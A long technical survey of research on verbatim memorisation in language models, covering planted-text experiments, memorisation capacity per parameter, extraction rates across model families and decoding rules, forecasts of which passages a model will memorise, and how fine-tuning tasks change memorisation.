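In an earlier experiment, described in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested whether a model could memorise a text from a single copy. They took saved checkpoints of the open Pythia models and continued training each one twice, once with the planted sequences and once without. The sequences were 256 tokens long and came from web pages newer than Pythia's training data. After one exposure, the longest stretch the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite was about 12 tokens on average, compared with about 5 for the same tokens in shuffled order.

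Those 12 tokens came from a set-up that favoured memorisation, with 128 sequences per training step. Larger batches led to less memorisation, and Pythia's original training used 1,024. Huang and colleagues also looked at sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had apparently memorised although they were rare in its training data. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. The rest were slight variants of other texts, regular patterns such as number sequences, or combinations of common phrases. All these sequences had either appeared in training more often than a count of exact matches suggests, or were ones the model could predict without memorising them.

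Huang and colleagues then tested how model quality affects memorisation by planting the same sequences at three points in one model's training. Later checkpoints, which predict text better, memorised longer stretches from the same number of exposures. The larger model also memorised more after 20 exposures than the smaller one did after 40. Models generally memorised ordinary text more easily than shuffled text, and the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens anyway. Memorisation therefore seems to build on a model's general ability to predict language, although the tests used only one family of models, mostly with 2.8 billion parameters or fewer.

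A single exposure can make a text more probable without making it extractable. In the OLMo experiment, one copy raised log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, which would make a 50-token passage about three times as probable. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 per token at 32 copies. Because token probabilities multiply, that would make a 50-token passage about 6 × 10¹⁵ times as probable. But a passage that started with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would still have a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, too low for any realistic amount of sampling to produce it.

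Larger models can need far fewer copies of a passage to memorise it. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, including long passages from public-domain books. With fewer than eight copies of a passage, no model reproduced a 50-token suffix exactly. With 128 copies and a 50-token prompt, the largest model continued 248 of 500 passages for 8,000 tokens without an error. The 3-billion-parameter model did this for three passages and the smallest for none.

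Larger models may memorise a text from a single copy. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that a 70-billion-parameter model memorised entire documents after a single pass. The difference from Huang and colleagues' 12 tokens can't be attributed to size alone, because the model families and training conditions also differed. But it shows that 12 tokens is not a general limit on what a model can memorise from one exposure.

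### How much a model can store

Researchers can also use planted text to measure a model's total capacity for memorisation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict their tokens better than chance only by memorising them.

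Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits of information and each string carries 704. A standard compression method can encode a string in −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p. The number of bits memorised is the saving:

704 − (−log₂ p) = 704 + log₂ p

For example, a string that the model gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits to encode instead of 704, so the model has memorised 604 bits of it. Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits over all the strings, then repeated the experiment with more and more strings until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

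By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so the model could store an average of about 0.002 bits per token.

Such a model could still have memorised particular passages. Suppose it needs 3 bits per token to encode a passage it has never trained on, or 150 bits for 50 tokens. Its 29 billion bits would then be enough for about 190 million such passages. The average is so low because that is only 0.06% of the 300 billion passages in the corpus. We can't tell from the average which passages the model stores or how completely.

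A model is far more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data. Storing the passage takes 150 bits whether it occurs once or 5,000 times, but the stored copy improves the model's predictions at every occurrence, so 5,000 occurrences save 750,000 bits in total. Even a novel of 100,000 tokens would need only 300,000 bits, or 0.001% of the model's capacity. The tiny average is therefore compatible with a model reciting a famous book.

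Morris and colleagues' tests on real text have the same limitation. Once the training set was large enough, the extraction rate for training text fell to the rate for unseen text, so predictability could explain all the remaining extraction. But they had carefully removed duplicates first, so the finding doesn't apply to passages that occur many times.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can train instead of changing the whole model. Morris and colleagues' capacity tests used models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating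 by a factor of 400. This matters little for the worked example, because a lower capacity would make the average even smaller without changing how unevenly a model can use that capacity.

### From planted text to ordinary training

More copies and larger models both increased memorisation in several independent experiments, on text as different as novels and biographies. The direction of these effects is therefore well supported, but the number of copies needed doesn't carry over in the same way. Commercial models may be much larger than the Hubble models, which favours memorisation, but they also train on far more text, which works against it by making each passage a smaller share of the training data. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the size of Hubble's larger corpus. No experiment of this kind has reproduced both the model size and the amount of training text, so a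 threshold such as 16 copies can't serve as a safety limit for a commercial model.

Planted copies are also normally exact and complete, whereas repeated text on the web often varies. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, each passage filled the model's input window during training, and the models recited it best when the prompt began at the start of that window. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even 64 tokens later, and longer prompts only partly made up for this. The 8,000-token recitations therefore show what is possible under favourable conditions, and would overstate the risk for a passage that a user quotes from the middle.

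Even the effect of repetition depends on how the model is trained. *Apertus* (2025) describes Swiss open models trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens of each passage when adjusting the model, so that the model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage. Neither the 8-billion- nor the 70-billion-parameter model reproduced planted book passages any more closely than unrelated books, however often the passages had appeared in the training data. Extrapolating from models trained in the usual way would greatly overestimate verbatim memorisation in these models.

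The effect of a planted document can survive the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. Banaei and colleagues put both of their OLMo models through the developer's full recipe for this training, and 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained. The effects on individual documents changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.32 between the effects before and after. A finding that a base model has memorised a particular document is therefore weak evidence that the chat version has too, even when the average across thousands of documents barely changes. Banaei and colleagues measured probabilities rather than outputs, so their result does not show how often the chat model would recite any of the documents.

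## Rates measured in open models with public training data

Experiments with planted text show what causes memorisation, but the rates they measure are for text that the experimenters chose and inserted. Researchers can measure how much of its ordinary training data a finished model has memorised only if the developer has released both the parameters and the corpus. They can then draw passages from the corpus and run the standard test on them. Few developers have released both. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, the best-known open-weight families, cannot be tested this way because nobody outside the companies has their full training data.

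### Three relations in the GPT-Neo models

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of web pages, books and code. A passage counted as extractable if greedy decoding produced its last 50 tokens exactly, given everything before them. Extraction rose log-linearly with three quantities, which means that each tenfold increase in the quantity added about the same number of percentage points:

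- **Model size.** A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies in the Pile, and completed far more of those with hundreds.
- **Prefix length.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues took equal numbers of passages at each level of repetition, up to about 900 copies, which made heavily repeated text far more common in the sample than in the Pile. When they drew passages at random instead, the largest model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%, even with 950-token prompts. A tenfold increase in model size raised the rate by about two percentage points in the random sample, compared with 19 in the first.

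Part of the rise from 33% to 65% with longer prompts may come from differences in the text, because each prompt length had its own set of passages. A 500-token passage that recurs word for word a hundred times is more likely than a 100-token one to be a licence or a template. The random sample, which didn't select for repetition, showed the same trend.

To check whether the text was simply predictable, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on different web text. The largest completed about 6% of the repetition-balanced sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger GPT-2 models did barely better than smaller ones.

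The researchers expected all three relations to hold cleanly in other model families, but only the one with model size did. Google's T5 models learn to fill gaps in a text, so they were tested on whether they could restore every missing token. Larger T5 models did this more often, but a T5 model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on only 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6%. More repetition did not always increase memorisation in T5, which memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space.

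Removing duplicates from the training data cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, perhaps because the procedure had missed some of them.

Meta's OPT models showed the largest discrepancy. The fraction of Pile passages they completed also rose with size, but the 66-billion-parameter model completed a smaller fraction than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had removed duplicates, and their corpus only partly overlapped with the Pile. Without access to that corpus, Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful data preparation had reduced memorisation or OPT had memorised other text instead.

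### Six families compared

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) used the same procedure to measure memorisation in 20 models from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, three generations of OLMo, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code. They drew 300,000 sequences from each domain of a family's training data, such as Wikipedia or one programming language. They prompted the model with 32 tokens from a sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if greedy decoding produced the next 32 exactly.

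Within each model family, the rate rose roughly log-linearly with model size. Between families, it differed by up to 100 times, with StarCoder the highest at nearly 10% and OLMo 1 the lowest. The table gives approximate rates calculated from the published counts, assuming 300,000 sequences for each domain listed. It leaves out Pythia, whose counts don't match the percentages in the rest of the paper.

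| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1 | 0.10% (1 billion parameters) | 0.20% (7 billion) |
| OLMo 2 | 0.93% (1 billion) | 2.3% (32 billion) |
| OLMo 3 | 1.1% (7 billion) | 1.7% (32 billion) |
| OpenLLaMA | 1.3% (3 billion) | 1.7% (13 billion) |
| StarCoder | 6.8% (1 billion) | 8.3% (7 billion) |

Much of the gap between StarCoder and OLMo 1 comes from differences in the text. At 7 billion parameters, StarCoder's rate is about 42 times OLMo 1's. But OLMo 1 completed 1.3% of the sequences from its own code domain, and StarCoder's rate is only about six times that. StarCoder's rate also varies widely between programming languages. The 7-billion-parameter model completed about 25% of sequences in Scala and 0.3% in R, so an average over all 21 of its domains depends heavily on which languages the sample includes.

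OLMo 3 has a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training corpus of 6 trillion tokens, which fits the dilution effect in the Hubble experiments. But other things also changed. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes new tools for removing duplicates across the whole corpus, which should reduce memorisation, and a method for sampling high-quality text more often, which should increase it.

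The two samples also contained different kinds of text. About a quarter of the sequences that OLMo 2 7B had memorised came from Flan, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions, many of them from templates. The OLMo 3 sample had no such domain. Without Flan, the rate for OLMo 2 7B drops from about 1.4% to 1.2%, close to the 1.1% for OLMo 3 7B. The rate for OLMo 2 32B drops from 2.3% to 2.0%, still above the 1.7% for OLMo 3 32B. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from Flan rather than from corpus size.

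A model with a lower memorisation rate can still have memorised more text if its training data was larger. For example, 1.2% of 6 trillion tokens is 72 billion, while 1.5% of 4 trillion is 60 billion. Chen and colleagues argue that the absolute amount grew from OLMo 2 to OLMo 3, citing totals of about 96,000 memorised sequences for OLMo 2 32B and 245,000 for OLMo 3 32B. That may well be true, but these totals don't show it, because they count only sampled sequences, and the samples came from 48 domains for OLMo 3 and only 14 for OLMo 2. Every domain also contributed equally, whatever its size, so an estimate for the whole corpus would have to weight each domain by its share of the training data.

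### Code, templates and prose

Chen and colleagues sorted the domains into structural text (mainly code and mathematics), semi-structural text and free text. Structural text made up the largest share of memorised sequences in most models, including about three quarters in Pythia. In every model family trained on more than just code, free text made up a larger share of memorised sequences in the largest model than in the smallest. In OpenLLaMA, for example, that share rose from 21.9% at 3 billion parameters to 28.1% at 13 billion.

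The shares of memorised text in each category can't be compared between model families, because the category labels changed from one family to the next. General web pages count as semi-structural for OLMo 1 but as free text for OLMo 3 and OpenLLaMA. Under the published labels, free text made up 16% of what OLMo 1 7B memorised and 45% of what OLMo 3 7B memorised. Counting OLMo 1's web pages as free text raises its share to roughly half, and the difference disappears. Other labels are also inconsistent, since OLMo 2's free text includes Flan, and Pythia's structural text includes the Enron emails, which most people would call prose.

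The number of domains sampled for each type of text also affects its share of the memorised text. Free text makes up 48% of what OLMo 3 32B memorised and code 44%, but the sample had 24 free-text domains and only 15 code domains. The model completed about 2.4% of the code sequences and 1.6% of the free-text sequences, while the 7-billion-parameter version completed about 1.8% and 1.0%. Code is therefore easier to extract from both models, but the relative gap is smaller in the larger one.

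Some of those completions may not be memorised. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes recitation from reconstruction, in which a model continues a pattern such as a numbered list or a repeated line. Code was easier to reconstruct than prose. The 32-token rule does not separate recitation from reconstruction, so the measured rates probably overstate memorisation more for code than for prose.

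### Where in the model memorisation depends on attention

Chen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that recitation depends on. They studied attention heads, small components in every layer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. They replaced one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, had the model regenerate a memorised sequence, and measured how many tokens changed. They then compared the most important fifth of heads across sequences and domains.

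In OLMo 3 32B, two memorised sequences from the same domain depended on nearly the same attention heads, with an overlap of 97%. Between domains, the average overlap was 22%, compared with 11% for heads picked at random. About 1.4% of heads were in the top fifth for every domain.

The distribution of important heads over the layers was similar within a family. The Pythia models had an average similarity of about 0.9, and the three OLMo generations also resembled one another. The distributions differed between families, and StarCoder's was the least like the others. In Pythia 12B the widely shared heads became steadily less common after the early-middle layers, while OLMo 2 13B had more of them in later layers. Chen and colleagues removed heads only while the models were reciting, so the heads common to all domains could be needed to generate any text.

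Later evidence also counts against a single location for memorisation. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off heads that a model didn't need for predicting ordinary text. With 729 of its 1,200 heads off, GPT-2 XL recited 473 of 5,540 memorised sequences under the 32-token rule, and it became slightly better at predicting the Wikipedia text used to choose the heads. Choosing heads with a different benchmark gave a different set, and switching those off also suppressed recitation. The method suppressed recitation in two Pythia models too. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads. They tested only greedy decoding, so repeated sampling might still produce the sequences. The redundant heads differed between models, so a developer couldn't reuse one model's list of heads on another.

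### How the counting rule changes the rate

The results so far use greedy decoding and exact matches, but probabilistic extraction gives very different rates for the same models and text. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the model with 12 billion. With top-k sampling and unlimited tries, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%.

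Those maximums include passages that would take an enormous number of tries to extract. With only a few tries, sampling extracts less than greedy decoding. If a passage counts only when sampling has at least an even chance of producing it, the smaller model needs more than 17 tries per passage to reach its greedy rate. If the required chance is 99.9%, it needs more than 169. A greedy rate can therefore understate what a persistent tester could extract and overstate what an ordinary user would see.

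Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can reverse the ranking of two models. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B were both trained on the Pile. On the Enron passages, Pythia had the higher rate under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of tries. A developer who chose the model with the lower greedy rate would therefore get the one that leaks more under sampling.

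Allowing small differences raises the rate again. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper and colleagues applied four rules to the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 under top-k sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

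The rate for passages newer than the training data stayed near zero under every rule, so the looser rules weren't just counting chance matches. The bottom-right figure is a lower bound, because the search can miss near-verbatim versions.

No fixed factor converts an exact-match rate into a near-verbatim rate. For Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, the exact wording's share of the total near-verbatim probability fell as model size increased. For OLMo 2 on Wikipedia it rose slightly, and for Pythia on the Enron emails it rose sharply. A correction taken from one of these settings and applied to another could therefore be wrong even about whether the share rises or falls with model size.

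The measured rate also depends on what counts as a correct continuation. In one of the GPT-Neo tests, the models reproduced the true ending of 15.8% of passages that occurred 100 times. When Carlini and colleagues accepted any output that appeared somewhere in the Pile, the rate was 32.6%.

### Which findings recur in other models

The finding with the widest support is that larger models memorise more than smaller ones in the same family. It holds for GPT-Neo, T5 and OPT and in all six families that Chen and colleagues tested. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model likewise memorised more than a 1-billion-parameter one trained under the same conditions. One exception appears in *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, where the largest mT5 model tested memorised less than a smaller one, possibly because its training was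 unstable.

Repetition also raises memorisation in most settings, but it is a poor predictor unless the type of text and the training method are known. The type of text can outweigh the number of copies, as it did for T5's blank passages, and a changed training objective can remove the effect of repetition, as it did in the Apertus models. Chen and colleagues found that memorised sequences tended to have more frequent tokens, with a lower frequency threshold in larger models. But the models also memorised some low-frequency sequences and failed to memorise some high-frequency ones, and token frequency is only a rough substitute for the number of times a whole passage occurs.

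The effect of prefix length is the least certain of the three. *Shared Path* compared prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens across several architectures and found that longer prompts usually revealed more memorisation. But Xu and colleagues found the reverse when a prompt began exactly where the training window had begun. Short prompts then produced the highest recall, and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models did worse as the prompt grew. In Pythia and StarCoder, fewer than 16 of the original 32 prompt tokens were often enough to recover the whole continuation of a memorised sequence.

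All three relations describe averages. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) computed extraction probabilities for individual sequences in Llama and OPT models. They found that 30.4% to 41.5% of the sequences were easier to extract with a shorter prefix or from a smaller model.

The size of an effect varies with the model and sample, even where its direction is always the same. Going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters roughly doubled the memorisation rate in OLMo 1, but raised it by about half in OLMo 2 and by less than a quarter in StarCoder. It is therefore reasonable to expect a larger model to memorise more than a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family, but finding out how much more requires testing the larger model.

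## Predicting one model's memorisation from another's

The most direct test of whether findings generalise is to predict which individual texts a model will memorise. If memorisation depends on properties that models share, testing one model should reveal which passages another will reproduce. A developer can't identify these passages just from knowing that a larger model will memorise more than a smaller one.

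Average trends are easier to predict. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly the Pythia models memorised text from each stage of their training. The pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well. But the method compares averages over whole batches of text, so it can't identify which individual passages were memorised.

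### Forecasts in pretraining

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a developer could cheaply predict which passages a model would memorise before starting pretraining, the long initial run that produces a base model. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, and counted a passage as memorised by the same 32-token rule as Chen and colleagues. They then used each smaller model's list of memorised passages to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise.

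Precision is the share of passages on the list that the large model also memorised. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that are on the list.

| Parameters of the smaller model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

The large model is therefore very likely to memorise a passage that the small one has memorised, but it may also memorise passages that the small one hasn't. For a developer worried about personal details, recall matters more than precision, because a miss means paying for the full run and getting a model that can leak the text. This is worse than discarding a cheap trial model or checking some harmless text after a false alarm. Pythia 12B memorised 1.62% of its 146 million training sequences, or about 2.4 million, so even a list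 of the sequences memorised by the 6.9-billion-parameter model would miss nearly half a million of them.

Most of the misses occur because small models memorise less, rather than because they memorise different text. Recall divided by precision is the length of the small model's list of memorised passages relative to the large model's. For the 70-million-parameter model this ratio is 21%, so recall could not have exceeded 21% even if the large model had also memorised every passage on the small model's list. A list also treats all the passages left off it alike, although the small model may have nearly memorised some of them.

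Using early checkpoints of the large model itself didn't solve the problem. After 16% of training, Pythia 12B had memorised only half of the passages it would eventually memorise, and recall passed 80% only after 72% of training. An earlier draft gave much higher figures for these checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The same trends appeared in Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

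More detailed measurements can make forecasts from an early checkpoint more accurate. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured how well Pythia 1B predicted each of 128 passages and how training updates affected that prediction. From a checkpoint 7% of the way through training, they could predict with 90.6% accuracy which passages the finished model would memorise. But half of their passages were memorised, whereas the figures from Biderman and colleagues imply a rate of about 0.9% for this model. At that rate, a classifier that was wrong 9.4% of the time about both kinds of passage would wrongly flag more than ten passages as memorised for every one it flagged correctly. Eichin and colleagues call their method a proof of concept because applying it to a whole training corpus is infeasible.

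They also couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the passages they took from the published lists of what Pythia had memorised, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. Some apparent forecasting errors may therefore be errors in the lists. Chance in training also limits prediction. When Liu and colleagues repeated their deletion experiment on the same data, the retrained models completed a similar number of deleted sequences each time, but only a core of those sequences was the same across runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still describe predicting the memorisation of specific sequences in pretraining as an open problem.

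### Forecasts before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already predict text, so a developer can measure how that model handles each new sequence before training on it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) used these measurements to forecast memorisation. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B on each of six datasets: web pages, mathematical web pages, books, code, emails and chatbot conversations. Each run made one pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens. A sequence counted as memorised if the fine-tuned model passed the standard 50-token test on it and the base model did not.

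The method has four steps:

1. Compute six features of each sequence. One is how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. The other five come from the untouched base model. They measure how surprising the sequence is, how evenly that surprise is spread over its tokens, how strongly the sequence would change the parameters, and how much a single trial training step on it would improve the model's prediction, in absolute and in relative terms.
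2. Fine-tune the model once and record which sequences it memorises.
3. Train a classifier to predict those results from the features.
4. Recompute the features for new data or a new model, and use the classifier to rank the new sequences by risk.

Borkar and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random memorised sequence above a random non-memorised one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For Pythia, the AUC within a single dataset ranged from 0.900 on conversations to 0.999 on books. These figures exclude duplicate sequences, which would have made the task easier.

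Much of the classifier's predictive power comes from surprise alone. A developer who inspected the 1% of web sequences with the lowest surprise under the base model would catch 89.1% of those that Pythia later memorised, compared with 94.6% using the full classifier. The other features helped much more on mathematical pages, where they raised the share caught from 39.1% to 73.5%.

### Transfer to other data, families and sizes

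Borkar and colleagues then trained the classifier in one setting and tested it in another. The last column gives the AUC when the classifier was trained and tested in the same setting.

| Test | AUC after transfer | AUC in the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, to a different dataset other than conversations (average) | 0.961 | 0.977 |
| Pythia, from another dataset to conversations | 0.765–0.849 | 0.900 |
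| To a different model family (average over six datasets) | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Qwen 0.5B to Qwen 14B, web pages | 0.965 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 0.5B to Qwen 14B, code | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Qwen 0.5B to Qwen 14B, conversations | 0.734 | 0.809 |

Conversations are the clear exception. Repetition within the fine-tuning data seems to explain much of this, because the base model can't be used to estimate how often a phrase occurs in data it wasn't trained on. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised conversation sequences with others that looked equally easy to learn, and found that the memorised ones shared far more phrases with the rest of the dataset. When they kept duplicates in the data, a classifier using only compressibility and duplicate counts reached an AUC of about 0.95 on conversations in all three families.

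The averages between datasets were lower for Qwen (0.916) and Llama (0.876) than for Pythia (0.961), possibly because they include conversations.

Transfer between families means that a rule carries over, such as the rule that sequences a model learns unusually fast are at high risk. The models may still memorise different texts, because a sequence that one base model learns quickly may be harder for another.

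In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same web text and compared which examples each model memorised. Within the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised 96% of the examples that the 1-billion-parameter model did. They found no overlap between families and concluded that each architecture memorises its own set of examples.

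That conclusion is probably too strong. The larger OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models memorised 8.90% and 3.45% of a million examples, so two lists drawn at random would share about 3,000 examples. All the families also memorised easily compressed text more often, which should increase the overlap. Finding no overlap suggests a problem with the comparison, perhaps because each family's tokeniser divides the text at different points. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much the lists differ.

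### Why testing a small model isn't enough

The Qwen models show the same asymmetry between sizes that Biderman and colleagues found in pretraining. Of the sequences that the 0.5-billion-parameter model memorised, the 14-billion-parameter model also memorised 93–95%. But the larger model memorised roughly 16 times as many web sequences and about four times as many code and conversation sequences. Testing only the small model would therefore identify about 6% of the web text that the large model memorised, and about a quarter of the code and conversations. Removing those sequences would leave most of the large model's memorised text in place.

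A classifier trained on the small model does better than the list because it also ranks the sequences that the small model didn't memorise. Prediction still works less well from the small model to the large one than from large to small. A classifier trained on the 14-billion-parameter model predicted the 0.5-billion-parameter model's memorisation with an AUC of 0.999 on web pages, 0.971 on code and 0.827 on conversations. The large model's greater number of memorised examples doesn't explain the advantage, since cutting it to match the small model's hardly changed the result. Borkar and colleagues suggest that the large model memorises a wider range of text, including the kinds that the small model memorises.

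### Predicting the order but not the rate

A developer can't tell from a good ranking how many sequences a model will memorise. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score were halved. Borkar and colleagues also trained the classifier on one memorised sequence for every three that weren't, whatever the true proportion, so its scores aren't estimates of the memorisation rate.

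Pythia memorised 0.015% of web sequences and 4.6% of emails under the same procedure, a 300-fold difference. Rates on the same dataset also differed between model families. A developer could reuse a classifier built for web pages to decide which emails to inspect first, but would be badly wrong to expect the same rate of memorisation.

Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with size approximately as a power law:

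memorisation rate ∝ Nᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was 0.39 for conversations, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web pages, so a tenfold increase in model size multiplied the rate by about 2.5, 2.7 and 6.8 respectively. This power law fitted better than the log-linear relationship Carlini and colleagues had found in pretraining.

The exponents are uncertain because they were fitted to only five model sizes. The 95% confidence interval for code runs from 0.15 to 0.72, so a tenfold increase in size could multiply the rate by anything from 1.4 to 5.2. The fitted curve is a poor basis for predicting the rate in a model much larger than 14 billion parameters.

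A higher memorisation rate also makes a fixed amount of inspection less effective. On code, the 1% of sequences ranked riskiest contained 29.5% of what the smallest Qwen model memorised, but only 8.8% of what the largest did. Part of this drop is unavoidable. The largest model memorised about 8% of all code sequences, so even a perfect 1% selection could contain only about an eighth of them. But recall also fell when 10% of sequences were selected, which is enough to include every memorised one, from 81.5% for the smallest model to 57.7% for the largest.

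Using the ranking to filter training data can still reduce memorisation substantially. Borkar and colleagues removed the 10% of sequences ranked riskiest and fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B again. Memorisation fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on code and from 4.87% to 2.90% on conversations, and almost disappeared on web pages, mathematical pages and books. Removing a random 10% reduced it by at most 7%.

### Conditions for using the method

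All the transfer results come from a single pass over the fine-tuning data. Developers often make several passes, which repeat every sequence and would probably raise the rates. Borkar and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier trained on one pass would still rank sequences well after several.

The classifier also needs features from every new model it is applied to, and five of the six require the model's probabilities or parameters. An outsider therefore couldn't train it on an open model and use it to find out what a closed commercial model has memorised. Even a developer with full access may save little processor time, because computing the features took about 1,100 hours in this study, compared with 370 for all the fine-tuning and testing. The features that need no trial training step take less time to compute, and on their own they transferred between families just as well, with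 an average AUC of 0.924.

The method doesn't solve the forecasting problem in pretraining either. A model's parameters are random when pretraining begins, so there is no informative base model for computing the features. A developer would have to use a smaller model or a partly trained one, as Biderman and colleagues did, and nobody has shown that this classifier would work with either.

The high scores on web pages and books also come from few examples, many of them boilerplate. Only about 70 of Pythia's memorised web sequences remained after duplicates and text that the base model could already complete were excluded. A random selection of them includes cookie notices, legal disclaimers, Bible verses and part of the US Declaration of Independence. Separating such text from ordinary web prose is easier than predicting which private records a model will memorise, so a developer who wants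 to protect personal details would need to test the classifier on private records.

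## How task, language, architecture and context change the result

Borkar and colleagues trained every model in their study to continue text. Developers also fine-tune models for narrower tasks, such as summarising articles or labelling reviews as positive or negative, and the task affects how much of the fine-tuning data a model reproduces.

### Fine-tuning for different tasks

In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-base, a 220-million-parameter Google model, separately for five tasks. They then gave each model the openings, usually 50 tokens long, of 10,000 texts from its fine-tuning data, and used a plagiarism detector to compare the output with the rest of each text. The detector counts paraphrases and condensed versions as well as exact copies, so the resulting memorisation rates aren't comparable with those from the standard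 50-token test.

| Task | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after | Exact copies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% | 4.23% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% | 0.02% |
| Sentiment classification | 0.78% | 0.80% | 0.04% |
| Question answering | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The large increases for summarisation and dialogue come mostly from matches that are not verbatim. Exact copies rose by only 0.65 percentage points for summarisation and not at all for dialogue. In both tasks, about 70% of the increase came from paraphrases that a follow-up check rated as low-confidence. Zeng and colleagues used the original model as their baseline, not text held out of the fine-tuning data. A model that has learned to write like a medical consultation may produce more loose matches even with consultations it never saw, so part of the increase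 could come from a change of style.

Because the datasets differed along with the tasks, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on the same clothing reviews, once to summarise them and once to classify their sentiment. The summarising model again memorised more, which is their best evidence that the task itself matters. They found a similar pattern in GPT-Neo 125M, which generates text from left to right. Its match rate rose from 25.2% to 44.3% for summarisation but only from 3.9% to 4.2% for sentiment.

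They suggest that some tasks require more information from the input. A few words may show whether a review is positive, but a summary has to reflect the whole article. In a simplified linear model, they represent a text as D tokens with d numbers each. A classifier must learn d + D values, while a summariser that recovers a k × K grid of hidden features must learn dk + DK, which is ten times as many if k and K are both 10. Consistent with this explanation, the models' attention was spread across the input for summarisation and dialogue, and concentrated on a few tokens for sentiment and question answering. But this evidence is only a correlation, and the linear model leaves out most of what a real network does.

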